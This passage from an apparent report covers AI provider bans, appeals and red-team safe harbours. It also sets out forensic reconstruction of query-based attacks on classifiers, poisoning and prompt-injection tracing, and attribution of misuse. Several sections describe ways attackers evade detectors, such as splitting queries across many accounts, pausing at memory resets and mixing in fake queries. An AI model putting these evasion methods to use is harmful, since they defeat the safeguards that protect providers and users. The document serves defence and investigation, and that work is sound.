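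The contract also limits what a lawsuit could achieve. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to arbitration, a private procedure that replaces the courts, unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account. They also forbid class actions, in which many users sue together. Anthropic's consumer terms do not require arbitration, but they require users to sue in San Francisco. OpenAI caps its liability at the fees the user paid in the past twelve months, and Anthropic at those paid in the past six, or at $100 if that is more. For a $20 monthly subscription, the caps are $240 and $120, much less than a lawyer would charge to review the case.

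A banned user still has a few remedies, though none is a general right to get the account back. OpenAI's terms exempt small claims courts from the arbitration rule, so a user could sue there to recover a prepaid fee. State discrimination law may help someone who can show that a provider excluded them because of their religion or origin. If a company advertises human review of appeals and doesn't provide it, consumer-protection authorities can treat that as deception.

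### A private user banned by software

Suppose a medical translator pays $20 a month for a chatbot and asks it about toxins in snake venom while translating a text on blood-pressure drugs. A safeguard classifier flags a dozen of her questions. Software closes her account, and the only reason given in the notice is a policy violation.

If she lives in France, she can argue that the ban was not reasonable and objective, because the questions were ordinary for her work. She can ask for a statement of reasons, though the provider may dispute that it is a hosting service. If she depends on the account for her income, Article 22 gives her a stronger claim to have a human look at the text she was translating. She can also sue in her local court, under French law if she has OpenAI's European contract.

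If she lives in Ohio, she can fill in the appeal form. If the provider rejects her appeal, she could try to get a refund for the unused part of her subscription. But Anthropic's terms exclude refunds after a violation, so she would first have to prove that she didn't commit one. That is difficult because the notice doesn't identify the questions that caused the ban.

In both countries, the internal appeal is the only remedy likely to restore her account within days, so its quality matters more to her than most of the law described above.

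### A business that loses its service because of one customer

Suppose a company sells a study assistant to 10,000 students and sends all their questions to a provider through one access key. One student spends a night trying to get past the safeguard classifier. The provider sees hundreds of flags on a single account and suspends it, so the other 9,999 students lose the assistant too.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow it to suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer "or any User" is breaking the rules. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the problem is solved, but it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. To terminate the contract for a breach, it must give 30 days' notice and a chance to fix the problem. It can suspend a customer without that delay, and for a product that depends on the service,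 suspension has the same immediate effect as termination.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business contract appears gentler. If an end user breaks the rules, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that person, and may do so itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. In a security emergency, OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to limit the suspension to what is necessary. But the contract also forbids the customer from letting end users bypass safeguards, so OpenAI could treat the student's attack as the company's own breach and suspend the whole service.

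The company has little legal protection against these clauses, because Article 22 protects only people and the P2B Regulation doesn't cover the company. The student has no contract with the provider and may never learn why the assistant disappeared.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that Anthropic cut off the firm Belo, leaving 60 employees without the tool. According to Belo's chief executive, the notice did not name the rule the firm had broken, and the only way to respond was a web form. The case shows that a business seeking an explanation can be in the same position as a private user, though this is one side's account and doesn't establish whether the suspension was justified.

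The best protection is for the company to attach a random but stable identifier to each student's questions, so that the provider can trace all the flags to one person and block only that person. The company should also limit how many questions each student can send, and give the provider a contact who answers at night. A provider that wants to spare innocent customers could offer gentler treatment only to companies that take these steps. A malicious customer could invent a new identifier for every attack, so the provider would still need to limit the total number of flags per account.

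### How many bans providers reverse

Anthropic publishes the most useful figures. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), updated in July, covers the first half of 2026. Figures for earlier periods come from its *Platform Security* (2025) and from the 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*. No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost access to AI services, reproduces the appeal figures for late 2025.

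| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and successful appeals rose about twenty-five-fold. Anthropic does not explain either increase or break down the bans by reason. The totals include bans for opening accounts from unsupported countries and for breaching the terms of service, as well as for misuse, so the figures do not show how many bans followed a flag from a safeguard classifier.

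OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes automated detection, human review and appeals but gives no numbers. It says the company "may" notify users of its reasons, which is weaker than the DSA's rule for hosting services.

### Why the share of appeals upheld is not the error rate

The 10.6% error rate for Anthropic's bans in early 2026 covers only people who appealed, about 3.5% of those banned. They are not a random sample, so the rate can't be applied to all bans. Someone with a thousand fake accounts will usually open new ones instead of appealing each ban. An innocent user has more reason to appeal, but may give up, miss the email or move to a competitor.

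If reviewers overturn only bans that really were mistakes, the number of wrongful bans is

wrongful bans = overturned bans / (a · s),

where a is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal and s is the share of those appeals that succeed. If every innocent user appealed and every such appeal succeeded, there would have been 42,000 wrongful bans, or 0.37% of the total. If one in ten appealed and half of them succeeded, there would have been 840,000, or 7.4%. If one in twenty appealed and a fifth of them succeeded, the figure would be 4.2 million, or 37%. The published numbers fit all of these cases.

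Even the lowest of these estimates could be too high. A reviewer may give a guilty user a second chance, and a correct ban then counts as overturned. The appeals decided in one half-year may also concern bans from the previous one.

Some corrections don't appear in appeal figures. PulseAugur's *OpenAI suspends user accounts by mistake* reproduces a post in which OpenAI announced that an issue had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly and that it was restoring access. When a provider finds a faulty rule and reverses all the bans it caused, the users don't have to appeal. A company that looks for its own mistakes could therefore report fewer successful appeals than one that waits for complaints.

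A provider can measure the error rate directly by having trained reviewers examine a random sample of bans without seeing the original decision. If they found 100 mistakes among 2,000 bans, the true rate would probably lie between 4% and 6%, assuming the reviewers judged correctly. The provider should break down the result by the reason for the ban, because a low average could hide a high error rate among, say, biologists. The base-rate calculation shows why a provider needs this check before it relies on flags.

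Human review of appeals is also affordable at this scale. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in early 2026. Spending 20 minutes on each would take roughly 730 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 90 reviewers. That is a considerable but not unreasonable expense for a company that closes 63,000 accounts a day.

### Researchers who attack in good faith

Researchers who test a classifier do the same things that its detectors are designed to flag. OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations", and Anthropic's terms contain a similar rule. Neither company's terms make an exception for research.

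In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, Marcus and Southen (2024) report that Midjourney closed Southen's account while he was testing whether its image generator would reproduce scenes from well-known films. Southen, a film artist, opened other accounts to continue the work, and Midjourney closed some of those too. He was testing a generator, but a researcher who probes a safeguard classifier runs at least the same risk. The bans didn't stop publication, but they may have discouraged other researchers. That effect is harder to document because abandoned studies leave no record.

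*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections for people who test a company's AI systems in good faith and follow accepted rules for reporting what they find. Under the legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue them. Under the technical safe harbour, it also protects their accounts from suspension. Independent reviewers, for example at a university, would decide who qualifies, so that a company couldn't exclude its critics. Several hundred researchers and other supporters signed an accompanying open letter.

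Companies have done more to protect security researchers from legal action than from automatic account closures. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise in their disclosure policies not to take legal action over security research that follows set rules. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs rewards programmes for reported security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it treat good-faith testing as authorised and grant limited exemptions from their terms. But a promise not to sue doesn't stop a detector from closing a researcher's account, since its only input is the queries.

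By 2026, researchers could also join programmes run by the companies, including Anthropic's tests with invited attackers, its verification programmes for security and life-science professionals, and OpenAI's separate access route for security work. These programmes protect participants' accounts in practice, but the company chooses the participants and usually the subject. For instance, someone who wants to show that a classifier discriminates against a dialect may not fit any of them.

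The main argument against a technical safe harbour is that attackers would pose as researchers. The danger is real but manageable, because a provider can protect an account from a ban without answering every question. It can still block dangerous answers, limit queries and record everything, while a human decides on any suspension. The owner of a protected account can't test whether bans work, but the simulated bans that Clymer and colleagues describe, in which testers lose time instead of their accounts, would solve this.

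### How much a provider should explain

Vague notices make sense for providers because an attacker can use a detailed explanation on the next account. The timing of a ban by the 2019 detector already reveals about 5.6 bits about its secret encoder. A notice that also identified the closest of the 50 stored pictures could reveal up to log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits more. If a safeguard classifier's notice showed which sentence triggered the flag, the attacker would change only that sentence.

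This argument justifies withholding only some details. Anthropic already tells developers the category of a blocked request, so an attacker learns nothing new if the ban notice repeats it. An innocent user often needs very little information to clear up a mistake. If the notice says that the account sent long series of nearly identical pictures, the owner of a security camera can explain at once. The notice can leave out the threshold and the number of matching hashes, which would help an attacker but not the camera's owner.

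A provider could therefore disclose the rule, the dates, the general pattern and the role of software, but keep scores, thresholds and exact triggers secret. The DSA seems to allow this, since it requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances" and sufficient for the user to contest the decision effectively.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice held in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case that data-protection law entitles a person affected by an automated decision to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A complex formula doesn't count as an explanation, but the company need not disclose the algorithm. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. An appeal body for banned users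 could similarly read the full file and tell the user only whether the evidence supports the ban.

A provider could also send a short notice on the day of the ban and a fuller one some weeks later, since details about a classifier lose most of their value to attackers once the provider has retrained it. Under Anthropic's European terms, the company gives reasons for taking down content unless doing so would, among other things, compromise an investigation. A similar exception for bans should have an end date, because otherwise a provider could call every case an open investigation.

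A provider might also give more detail to users who verify their identity. This would make it harder for an attacker to collect explanations through hundreds of accounts, but innocent people would have to give up some privacy to learn what they had supposedly done. A question from a reviewer may help them more than a longer explanation. For example, "What were you using these pictures for?" reveals almost nothing about the detector, and an innocent user can answer it in one line.

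## Reconstructing an attack from query logs

A provider has to find out what the sender did before it can decide an appeal, repair its classifier or take a harsher step than a ban. It does this through forensic analysis, which means examining the stored records after the event. An investigator can take days and use later queries to make sense of earlier ones, whereas a live detector has to work within a few milliseconds per query and can use only the queries that have already arrived. For example, a photograph that looked ordinary when it was sent may turn out to be the start of an attack once thousands of near-copies follow it.

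The investigator can also search with a much looser measure of similarity, because a person will check the matches before anyone loses an account. But while a detector only has to raise an alarm, the investigator has to account for the whole sequence of queries, including those that don't fit, and rule out innocent explanations, such as a security camera sending similar images.

### What a log has to contain

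| Field | What the investigator loses without it |
|---|---|
| The input, or an encoding of it | Any way to find related queries; with an encoding alone, any way to see what the user sent |
| The answer the user received | The difference between a successful query and a failed one, and any estimate of what the attacker learned |
| The classifier's score for each label | The drift in confidence that separates an attack from a series of similar but innocent pictures |
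| The exact time, from one clock | The order of the queries, and so the evidence that each one depended on earlier answers |
| The account | The way the attacker divided the work, and the user to whom any response applies |
| Network addresses and payment data | Links between accounts that look unrelated |
| The version of the classifier | The ability to reproduce its answers or test where its weakness lay |
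| The version, threshold and secret values of the detector | The reason why it flagged some queries and missed others |

An investigator who has the original picture and the right version of the classifier can usually recompute the label and the scores, but cannot recover the picture from the other fields in the log. Recomputing also doesn't show what the user received if the provider rejected the query or gave a false answer, so the log should record the response sent to the user as well as the classifier's output.

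### An invented attack, step by step

Suppose a provider runs a classifier that sorts product photographs into ten categories, and an online marketplace uses it to block listings for handguns. The provider uses the 2019 detector and suspends an account at its tenth flag. In March it suspends an account that has sent 510 queries. The flagged pictures look like a power drill with a faint image of a pistol in it.

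The investigator first preserves the records by stopping scheduled deletion for the period in question, copying the log, and computing a hash of the copy so that anyone can later check whether it has been altered. The copy should include the classifier and the detector as they were at the time, because an update could make the answers impossible to reproduce. NIST, the American standards agency, revised its general incident-response guidance, SP 800-61, in April 2025. Under the framework behind that guidance, organisations should preserve the integrity and origin of incident data, record the investigators' actions, and look for the root cause. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published an *AI Incident Response Framework* the same year, which adds records specific to AI systems, such as prompts and the tool calls of AI agents.

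The search starts from the query that raised the first flag. The detector compared it only with pictures from the same account, but the investigator looks for similar pictures from every account, flagged or not. Comparing whole pictures would be slow. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with a million others on an ordinary server. At that rate, comparing one picture with a week's log of ten million would take almost four hours. The investigator can save time by comparing encodings first, then comparing whole pictures only for the few thousand closest matches.

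In the example, the search finds 100 more accounts, each of which sent exactly 50 similar pictures. The 2019 detector flagged none of them because it cannot flag an account before its 51st query. The whole attack therefore used 5,510 queries, and the detector flagged ten of them.

The investigator then searches again from each match, since the first and last pictures of an attack may have little in common. This can draw in innocent users, such as forty sellers who each uploaded the manufacturer's photograph of the same drill. The investigator can rule them out because their pictures are exact copies, arrive at unrelated times and are not followed by altered versions.

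The next task is to order the remaining queries and work out which led to which. *Query Provenance Analysis* describes a suitable structure, although its purpose is live detection. It treats each query as a point, links it to the most similar earlier queries, and labels each link with the degree of similarity. An attacker sends a burst of queries around one picture to estimate the direction of the next step, takes that step, and sends a new burst around the new picture. This "spread and advance" pattern, repeated many times, forms a regular tree, whereas innocent queries form loose, irregular clusters.

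The tree seems hard to hide, even when the attacker disguises individual queries. OARS, the attack that learns how different its queries must be to pass a detector, succeeded in 77.63% of attempts against Blacklight but in only 4.08% against a detector that examined the tree and had a false positive rate of 0.04%. These figures measure how well the detectors block attacks in progress, not how accurately an investigator could reconstruct one afterward.

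In the example, the tree spans the accounts. Each account's first picture arrives a few seconds after the previous account's last picture and lies one step further along the same path. It is unlikely that 101 strangers produced this pattern.

The investigator then looks for both ends of the path. The attacker began with an ordinary photograph of a drill and moved it towards a photograph of a pistol while keeping the label "power drill". The photograph of the drill is in the log, but the attacker may never have submitted the pistol. Attacks of this type often mix the current picture c with the original o to find the border between two labels. The result is

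m = c + t · (o − c),

where t is the share of the original in the mixture. If the log contains both c and m, the investigator can solve for the original: o = c + (m − c)/t. Such a search often begins with an equal mixture, for which o = 2m − c. If t is unknown, the investigator can try several values until the result looks like a photograph. Small values work less well because dividing by t magnifies every rounding error.

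Using the original picture of the pistol, the investigator can identify the last successful picture, which is the one closest to the original that the classifier still labeled "power drill". Later queries may follow it in the log, because the attacker may have kept trying to improve the result. For example, query 5,482 might differ from the original by no more than 0.04 in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the 28 queries after it might be failed refinements.

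To find out whether anyone used that picture for a real listing, the investigator searches the marketplace's own traffic, allowing for the small changes that resizing and compression cause. The search finds six uploads from two days later, all labeled "power drill", and the marketplace confirms that they belong to six listings for handguns. Finding no match would have proved much less, because the attacker could have cropped the picture, used it on another service or kept it for later.

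The investigator can first set an upper limit on how much the attacker learned. Each answer is one of ten labels and carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, so 5,510 answers carry at most about 18,300 bits. The real figure must be far lower, since nearly all the answers near the border were one of the same two labels. It matters more to the provider whether the attacker can easily repeat the success. To test this, the investigator can add the same pixel changes to 200 other photographs of pistols and count how many pass as drills. If 150 pass, the attacker has a reusable method, whereas if only three do, the attacker has little more than one useful picture. All 100 later accounts stopped at exactly 50 queries, so the attacker had apparently also worked out that the detector needs 50 stored queries, which remains useful to know when attacking the next version of the classifier.

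The same steps apply to a chatbot with a safeguard classifier, but the investigator has to group the messages by their aim instead of their wording. The log must contain the whole conversation, including the files and web pages that the model read. Someone with the right expertise has to read the answers to identify the last successful attempt, because a jailbreak can produce an answer that sounds confident but is wrong or useless.

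### Repairing the classifier and looking for repeats

The provider can block the successful attack picture and its near-copies within minutes, and the marketplace can recheck recent drill listings. Adding the attack pictures to the training data with the correct label takes longer and may achieve little, because the attacker can start again from another photograph. Broader training on adversarial examples helps more, but in Chen and colleagues' experiment it nearly doubled the error rate on ordinary pictures.

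To test the repair, the provider should run the whole attack again with the same two photographs and count the queries it needs. Sending the logged queries to the new classifier is not enough, because the attacker chose them to follow the old border between "pistol" and "power drill", and retraining has moved that border. If the new attack succeeds after 6,000 queries instead of 5,482, the retraining has hardly helped.

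The detector needs repair too, since it missed 5,500 of the 5,510 queries. It would have connected them if it had used one memory shared by all accounts. The provider can also search the older log for groups of accounts that stopped at exactly 50 similar queries, which may reveal earlier attacks, and keep that search running in case the attacker returns.

### Hashes against raw inputs

The example assumed that the provider had kept the pictures, but the published detectors avoid doing so. The 2019 detector keeps encodings instead. An investigator can use these to find similar queries and order them, but not to see whether they show a pistol or a cat. Someone with access to the encoder might still find a picture that produces nearly the same numbers, so the encodings are not anonymous.

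Blacklight's fingerprints reveal even less. An investigator who already has a suspicious picture, perhaps from a customer's complaint, can compute its fingerprint and check whether anyone submitted something similar. But nobody can see what a user sent from the fingerprint alone, so the investigator in the example would have had no pistol to recover, no final picture to test and nothing to use for retraining.

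Long attacks are also harder to reconstruct. Whenever Blacklight empties its memory, it changes the salt, the secret random number in its hashes. The same picture then produces entirely different hashes, so the provider could not compare Monday's fingerprints with Wednesday's even if it had archived them. Li and colleagues simulated an attack that pauses at each reset. Such an attack would leave one or two fragments a day that the fingerprints could not link. Similarly, encodings from an old version of the encoder may not be comparable with those from a new one.

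The provider could keep the old salts with the old fingerprints. An investigator who has a picture could then compute its fingerprint under each salt and search the fingerprints from every period. But the hashes resist reversal only while the salt remains secret. For small pictures, Blacklight hashes segments of 20 values, each rounded to one of about six levels. A computer testing a billion segments per second could try all 6²⁰ (about 3.7 × 10¹⁵) possibilities in about six weeks. It would recover only fragments, because a fingerprint covers at most a third of a small picture and doesn't record where each segment belongs. For large photographs, where a segment has 50 values, trying every possibility is infeasible.

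Storage space is a weaker reason than privacy for keeping only hashes. Li and colleagues put a million fingerprints at about 2 gigabytes. Uncompressed, a million CIFAR-10 pictures take up about 3 gigabytes, and a million of the larger ImageNet pictures about 150. Most companies could afford to store that much for a few weeks. A provider can meet part of the privacy objection by encrypting the pictures, keeping the key away from the staff who run the service, and opening only the records that an investigation needs.

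### Inferring the method and the aim

Sometimes the provider has the adversarial example but not the queries that led to it, because the attacker prepared it elsewhere or the log has expired. Researchers try to recover information about the attacker from the altered image itself, such as the exact changes to its pixels, which *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) calls the "reverse engineering of deceptions". Knowing the attack method would help a provider choose the right repair and connect attacks that used the same software.

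*Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (Nicholson and Emanuele, 2023) tested whether a neural network can recognise which attack method produced an adversarial example. The researchers applied five attacks to photographs from ten classes, four of them at four strengths each, for a total of 17 combinations of attack and strength. They trained the network on about 124,000 successful adversarial examples and tested it on about 52,000 others. Random guessing would have been right about 6% of the time.

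| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The exact pixel changes | 99.4% |
| An estimate of the changes from JPEG compression | 85.1% |
| An estimate from compressed sensing, another method of rebuilding a picture | 55.4% |
| The altered picture itself | 54.8% |

Compressing an altered picture tends to remove the attacker's tiny changes, so the JPEG estimate subtracts the compressed version from the altered one to approximately recover them. The result also contains some of the picture's own fine detail, which may explain part of the gap between 85.1% and 99.4%. The network was wrong more often on weaker attacks. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four very weak versions of one attack, accuracy with the JPEG estimate fell to 72.1%, while accuracy with the exact changes was still 97.2%.

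This method can be considerably more useful if the query log contains the original photograph, or mixtures from which the investigator can recover it, because subtracting the original gives the exact changes. With such a log, though, the investigator can probably identify the attack from the order of the queries anyway. Only one of the five attacks in the experiment works by sending queries, and Nicholson and Emanuele did not test attacks missing from the training data or attackers who try to disguise their method.

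An earlier paper, *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2021), reports success with several attacks that its network had not seen in training. This single network detects an attack, names its type and estimates its settings. It identified one strong attack 99.9% of the time and the weakest one 76% of the time. It recognised only 86% of unaltered pictures as unaltered, so running it over a whole log would wrongly flag about one unaltered picture in seven. It is therefore suitable only for pictures that other evidence already connects with an attack.

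If the provider interrupts an attack early, the log contains no finished adversarial example, and the investigator may not know which wrong label the attacker wanted. In face recognition, that label would be the name of the person the attacker hoped to impersonate. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *AdvMind*, try to infer it from the queries. Their method first divides the queries into rounds and estimates the picture at the centre of each. The line from one centre to the next shows where the attacker is heading. For every possible label, the method then computes the direction in which the classifier's own gradient would lead an attacker who wanted that label. A label's score is

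score = (d · g) / (‖d‖ ‖g‖),

where d is the attacker's actual step and g the step that the label would suggest. The score is 1 if the two directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The method converts the scores into probabilities, multiplies them over all rounds and chooses the label with the highest result.

In the tests, each round had 100 queries, and the defender won if it identified the target with enough confidence before the attack succeeded. Within ten rounds, the basic version won about 50% of the time on two collections of small pictures and about 90% of the time on skin photographs and faces. Both results are well above chance. The face collection, for example, contained 50 people. An investigator with a complete log would have more rounds and no deadline, so they might well identify the target more often.

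Attackers can obscure their aim by mixing in fake queries, which reduced the basic inference method's success by around 10% on the small pictures and 30% on the others. Estimating the centre more robustly recovered much of that loss. On CIFAR-10, both the inference and the attack failed once about 60% of the queries were fake. The most prominent result, about 75% accuracy after three rounds, does not carry over to logs, because the provider had to alter its answers during the attack to make the attacker's next steps more revealing.

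Of these methods, the one by Pang and colleagues fits a query log best. It computes gradients at each centre, so it needs the raw pictures and the exact version of the classifier, and would not work if the log stored only hashes. It also assumes a single attacker on an account. In the example with 101 accounts, the investigator would first have to join the queries into one sequence.

### Tracing the source of an error

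A classifier's error can also come from its training data. In a poisoning attack, someone plants misleading examples in that data so that the classifier later misjudges certain inputs. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) traces one such error back to the examples that caused it. Its method groups the training examples by their effect on the classifier, then removes the groups that weren't responsible for the error until only the poisoned examples remain. Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, more than 98% of the examples the method singled out were poisoned, and it found about 97% of the poisoned ones.

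*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) finds that this method works less well when the training data are unbalanced. The paper also extends the idea to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own devices and send only updates to a central server. The server stores the model and the participants' updates at selected points during training. When a suspicious error appears later, the server uses these records to identify the participants who caused it.

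A query log can contain the input that a poisoned classifier misjudged, but the rest of the evidence of poisoning is in the training records. Most classifier services therefore need to investigate poisoning and query attacks separately, although the investigations overlap if the service learns from its users. A spam filter that retrains on messages marked "not spam" should record which account supplied each example, because a spammer with a few thousand mailboxes could train it to accept their messages.

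For language models, the misleading material is often in the text that the model reads before it answers. An attacker may hide an instruction in a web page (prompt injection) or plant false statements in a database that the model consults. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) looks for the passages responsible for a given wrong answer. Testing every combination of passages would take far too long, so it narrows the search quickly. To find K passages, it divides the text into about 2K groups, scores each group, keeps the K with the highest scores, splits each of these in half and repeats until every group is a single passage.

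The score measures how much a group raises the probability that the model gives the same answer again. The increase depends on which other passages are in the model's input. An instruction to output Bob's favourite phrase, for instance, has no effect unless another passage gives that phrase. The method therefore adds the groups in several random orders and records the increase each time. The Shapley value, the usual approach, averages all the increases. Wang and colleagues average only the largest, for example the top 20%, because a group may have an effect only in the few orders where the group it depends on comes first. They also run several scoring methods and take the highest score for each passage.

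In the prompt-injection tests, a malicious instruction was hidden five times in documents that averaged between 10,000 and 18,000 words and were split into 100-word passages. Between 94% and 98% of the passages the method reported were malicious, and it found between 77% and 84% of all malicious passages. It found 89% of the false statements planted in a database for one collection of questions and about 80% for two others.

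Wang and colleagues achieved much of this success with a simpler method, which gives the model one passage at a time and checks whether it still produces the wrong answer. On the long documents, this method scored within one percentage point of the full search and took about 4 or 5 seconds instead of 6 to 11 minutes. With the planted statements, it scored 2 to 3 points worse. An investigator could begin with the simple method and use the full search when no single passage explains the answer. Asking the model to name its sources is a poor substitute, because an injected instruction can mislead it about those too. On the long documents, no more than a quarter of the passages it named were malicious.

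This type of tracing works on a chatbot's query log if the log includes everything the model read and someone has already recognised the answer as wrong. It can also clear an account holder. If a safeguard classifier flags a conversation because of an instruction in a web page, tracing may show that the user asked an ordinary question and someone else wrote the dangerous instruction.

### How long a provider may keep the log

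The law and the provider's own promises limit how much data can be kept for an investigation. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary, but it doesn't set a fixed number of days. Its preamble recognises network security as a legitimate interest, so a provider can justify keeping a log to investigate attacks, but not keeping every picture for ten years in case one becomes useful. A hash linked to an account is still personal data. Users can demand that a provider delete their data, but the provider may refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim.

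Companies often change their published retention periods. At the end of 2025, OpenAI normally kept the abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days. When Anthropic's classifiers flagged a conversation as a violation, the company kept the conversation for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven.

A rule that keeps only flagged content would have failed in the invented attack. The detector flagged ten queries, all from one account. Even if the provider had kept everything from that account, it would have lost the 5,000 queries from other accounts, which made up 91% of the attack and included the successful picture. A 30-day log is also of little use against a very patient attacker. At any time, it would hold less than 3% of the three-year attack on Blacklight that Li and colleagues simulated.

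Some business customers have contracts under which the provider does not store their inputs. If the marketplace in the example had such a contract, the provider could not have searched its traffic for the six listings. The provider could have sent the marketplace the successful picture and asked it to search its own records, but this would have worked only if the marketplace kept them. Anthropic's 2025 terms for such customers still allowed the company to keep the results of its safety classifiers, which show when a flag occurred but not what the user wrote.

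A court can override a provider's deletion schedule. In May 2025, an American court hearing the *New York Times* copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September. Users who had deleted their chats had no say in this. Providers therefore have a reason to keep less data, since they cannot promise that only their own investigators will read the logs.

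The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, including some classifiers, to log events automatically. Both the provider and the organisation that uses the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Spam filters and ordinary image-labelling services are generally not high-risk, so these duties generally will not apply to them.

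Even where a log is required, it may contain too little to reconstruct an attack. The Act requires logs to record events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but generally not every input. For systems that identify people at a distance, it specifically requires recording the input that led to a match. If an attacker successfully impersonated someone, that log would contain the final picture but could lack the thousands of failed attempts that show how the attacker produced it.

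A provider can reduce the conflict between privacy and evidence by searching for related queries as soon as a flag appears, while they are still in the short-term log. It can then save the suspicious sequence from all accounts, set a date to review whether it still needs those records, and let everything else expire on schedule. In the example, the provider would have kept 5,510 of the ten million pictures.

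## Identifying who was behind an attack and proving it in court

Reconstructing an attack shows what the attacker did, but a provider that wants to sue or publicly accuse someone must also show who did it. Attribution is the conclusion, with a stated confidence, that a particular person or group carried out an attack. Providers attribute attacks at three levels, and a provider can be sure that a single operator ran a hundred accounts without knowing who that operator is.

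| Conclusion | Typical evidence | Innocent explanations to exclude | A test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator runs these accounts | Shared payment cards or network addresses, coordinated timing, repeated wording | An office network, a VPN, a reseller, a prompt copied from a forum | Does one account continue work that another began? |
| The accounts belong to this group | Output that appears on the group's channels, servers known from earlier attacks, tips from other companies | A contractor, an imitator, a server rented to several groups | Did the account hold the material before the group published it? |
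| This named person is responsible | Payment and login records, identity documents, admissions | A stolen key, card or identity, a shared computer, a false accusation | Do records from unconnected sources give the same name? |

### Linking accounts to one another

In the invented attack on the marketplace's classifier, 101 accounts took turns, and each continued from the picture where the previous one had stopped. No shared office network could explain that. Most links are weaker, and a provider that looks for them across its whole service will find many by chance. N accounts form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so if two unrelated accounts match with probability p, the expected number of false links is

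p · N(N − 1)/2.

If a service has a million accounts and any two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of matching, comparing every pair will produce about 500,000 false links on average. Comparing every account with one known attack account will produce about one. Starting from a confirmed attack is therefore much safer than searching the whole service for accounts that look related.

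A second signal helps greatly if it is independent of the first. If unrelated accounts also had a one-in-a-million chance of sharing a payment card, the full search would produce only half a false link on average. But the signals are often not independent. Suppose a reseller buys 500 accounts with one card and forwards its customers' requests through one server, using one program. The accounts share a card, a network address and technical details of their requests, but all three matches have the same cause. An investigator would be right to conclude that one operator runs the accounts, but wrong to blame the reseller's 300 customers for an attack by one of them, or to count every query from those accounts as part of it. The investigator has to separate the customers by what they sent, for example by checking which pictures belong to one search.

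Repeated wording is weak evidence that accounts are connected if the wording is public, because thousands of strangers may paste the same jailbreak from a forum. A private file name or an unusual spelling mistake that recurs in 40 accounts is much less likely to be a coincidence.

### How OpenAI connects accounts with a group

AI companies publish some of their attributions in threat reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers scams, propaganda and attempts to approach officials rather than attacks on classifiers, but the evidence is of the same kind.

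In its "Fish Food" case, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that it linked to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. The users wrote prompts mostly in Russian and asked for texts in Russian, English and Spanish. OpenAI found some of these texts on Rybar's channels and website. The main user also asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could offer to clients, and to edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa. The most ambitious of these projects had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000.

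OpenAI then looked for the other texts the main user had generated. The user had obtained seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. None of the X and Telegram accounts that posted such comments declared a connection with Rybar. Six strangers are very unlikely to have independently written texts identical to one user's batch, so the match shows that the texts had a common source. But one person may not have controlled all six accounts, because a supplier could have sent the texts to six customers. OpenAI says it could not confirm how the texts reached the accounts, some of which also posted material that ChatGPT had not written.

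The texts on Rybar's channels support the conclusion about the group if ChatGPT produced them before Rybar posted them. If Rybar posted them first, the user could have been a researcher translating public posts. The business plans make that unlikely, but they are equally consistent with a freelancer and a member of staff. OpenAI named no individual, and its evidence about the group would not have been enough to identify one.

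It is more cautious about location, saying only that at least some of the accounts "likely originated in Russia". In another case, "Silver Lining Playbook", it judged that a few accounts were likely from China because the users wrote in Simplified Chinese, were mostly active during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs. The accounts drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy, and Hong Kong normally uses Traditional characters, so the Simplified characters count against the cover story. They are weaker evidence that the users were in mainland China, since Singapore also uses Simplified characters and is in the same time zone, so "likely" is about the strongest claim these signals can support.

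Outsiders can read the public posts in the Fish Food case, but they can't check whether ChatGPT generated them, when it did so, or which other accounts OpenAI examined and ruled out, because all of that depends on OpenAI's own logs.

### Anthropic's account of the model-copying campaigns

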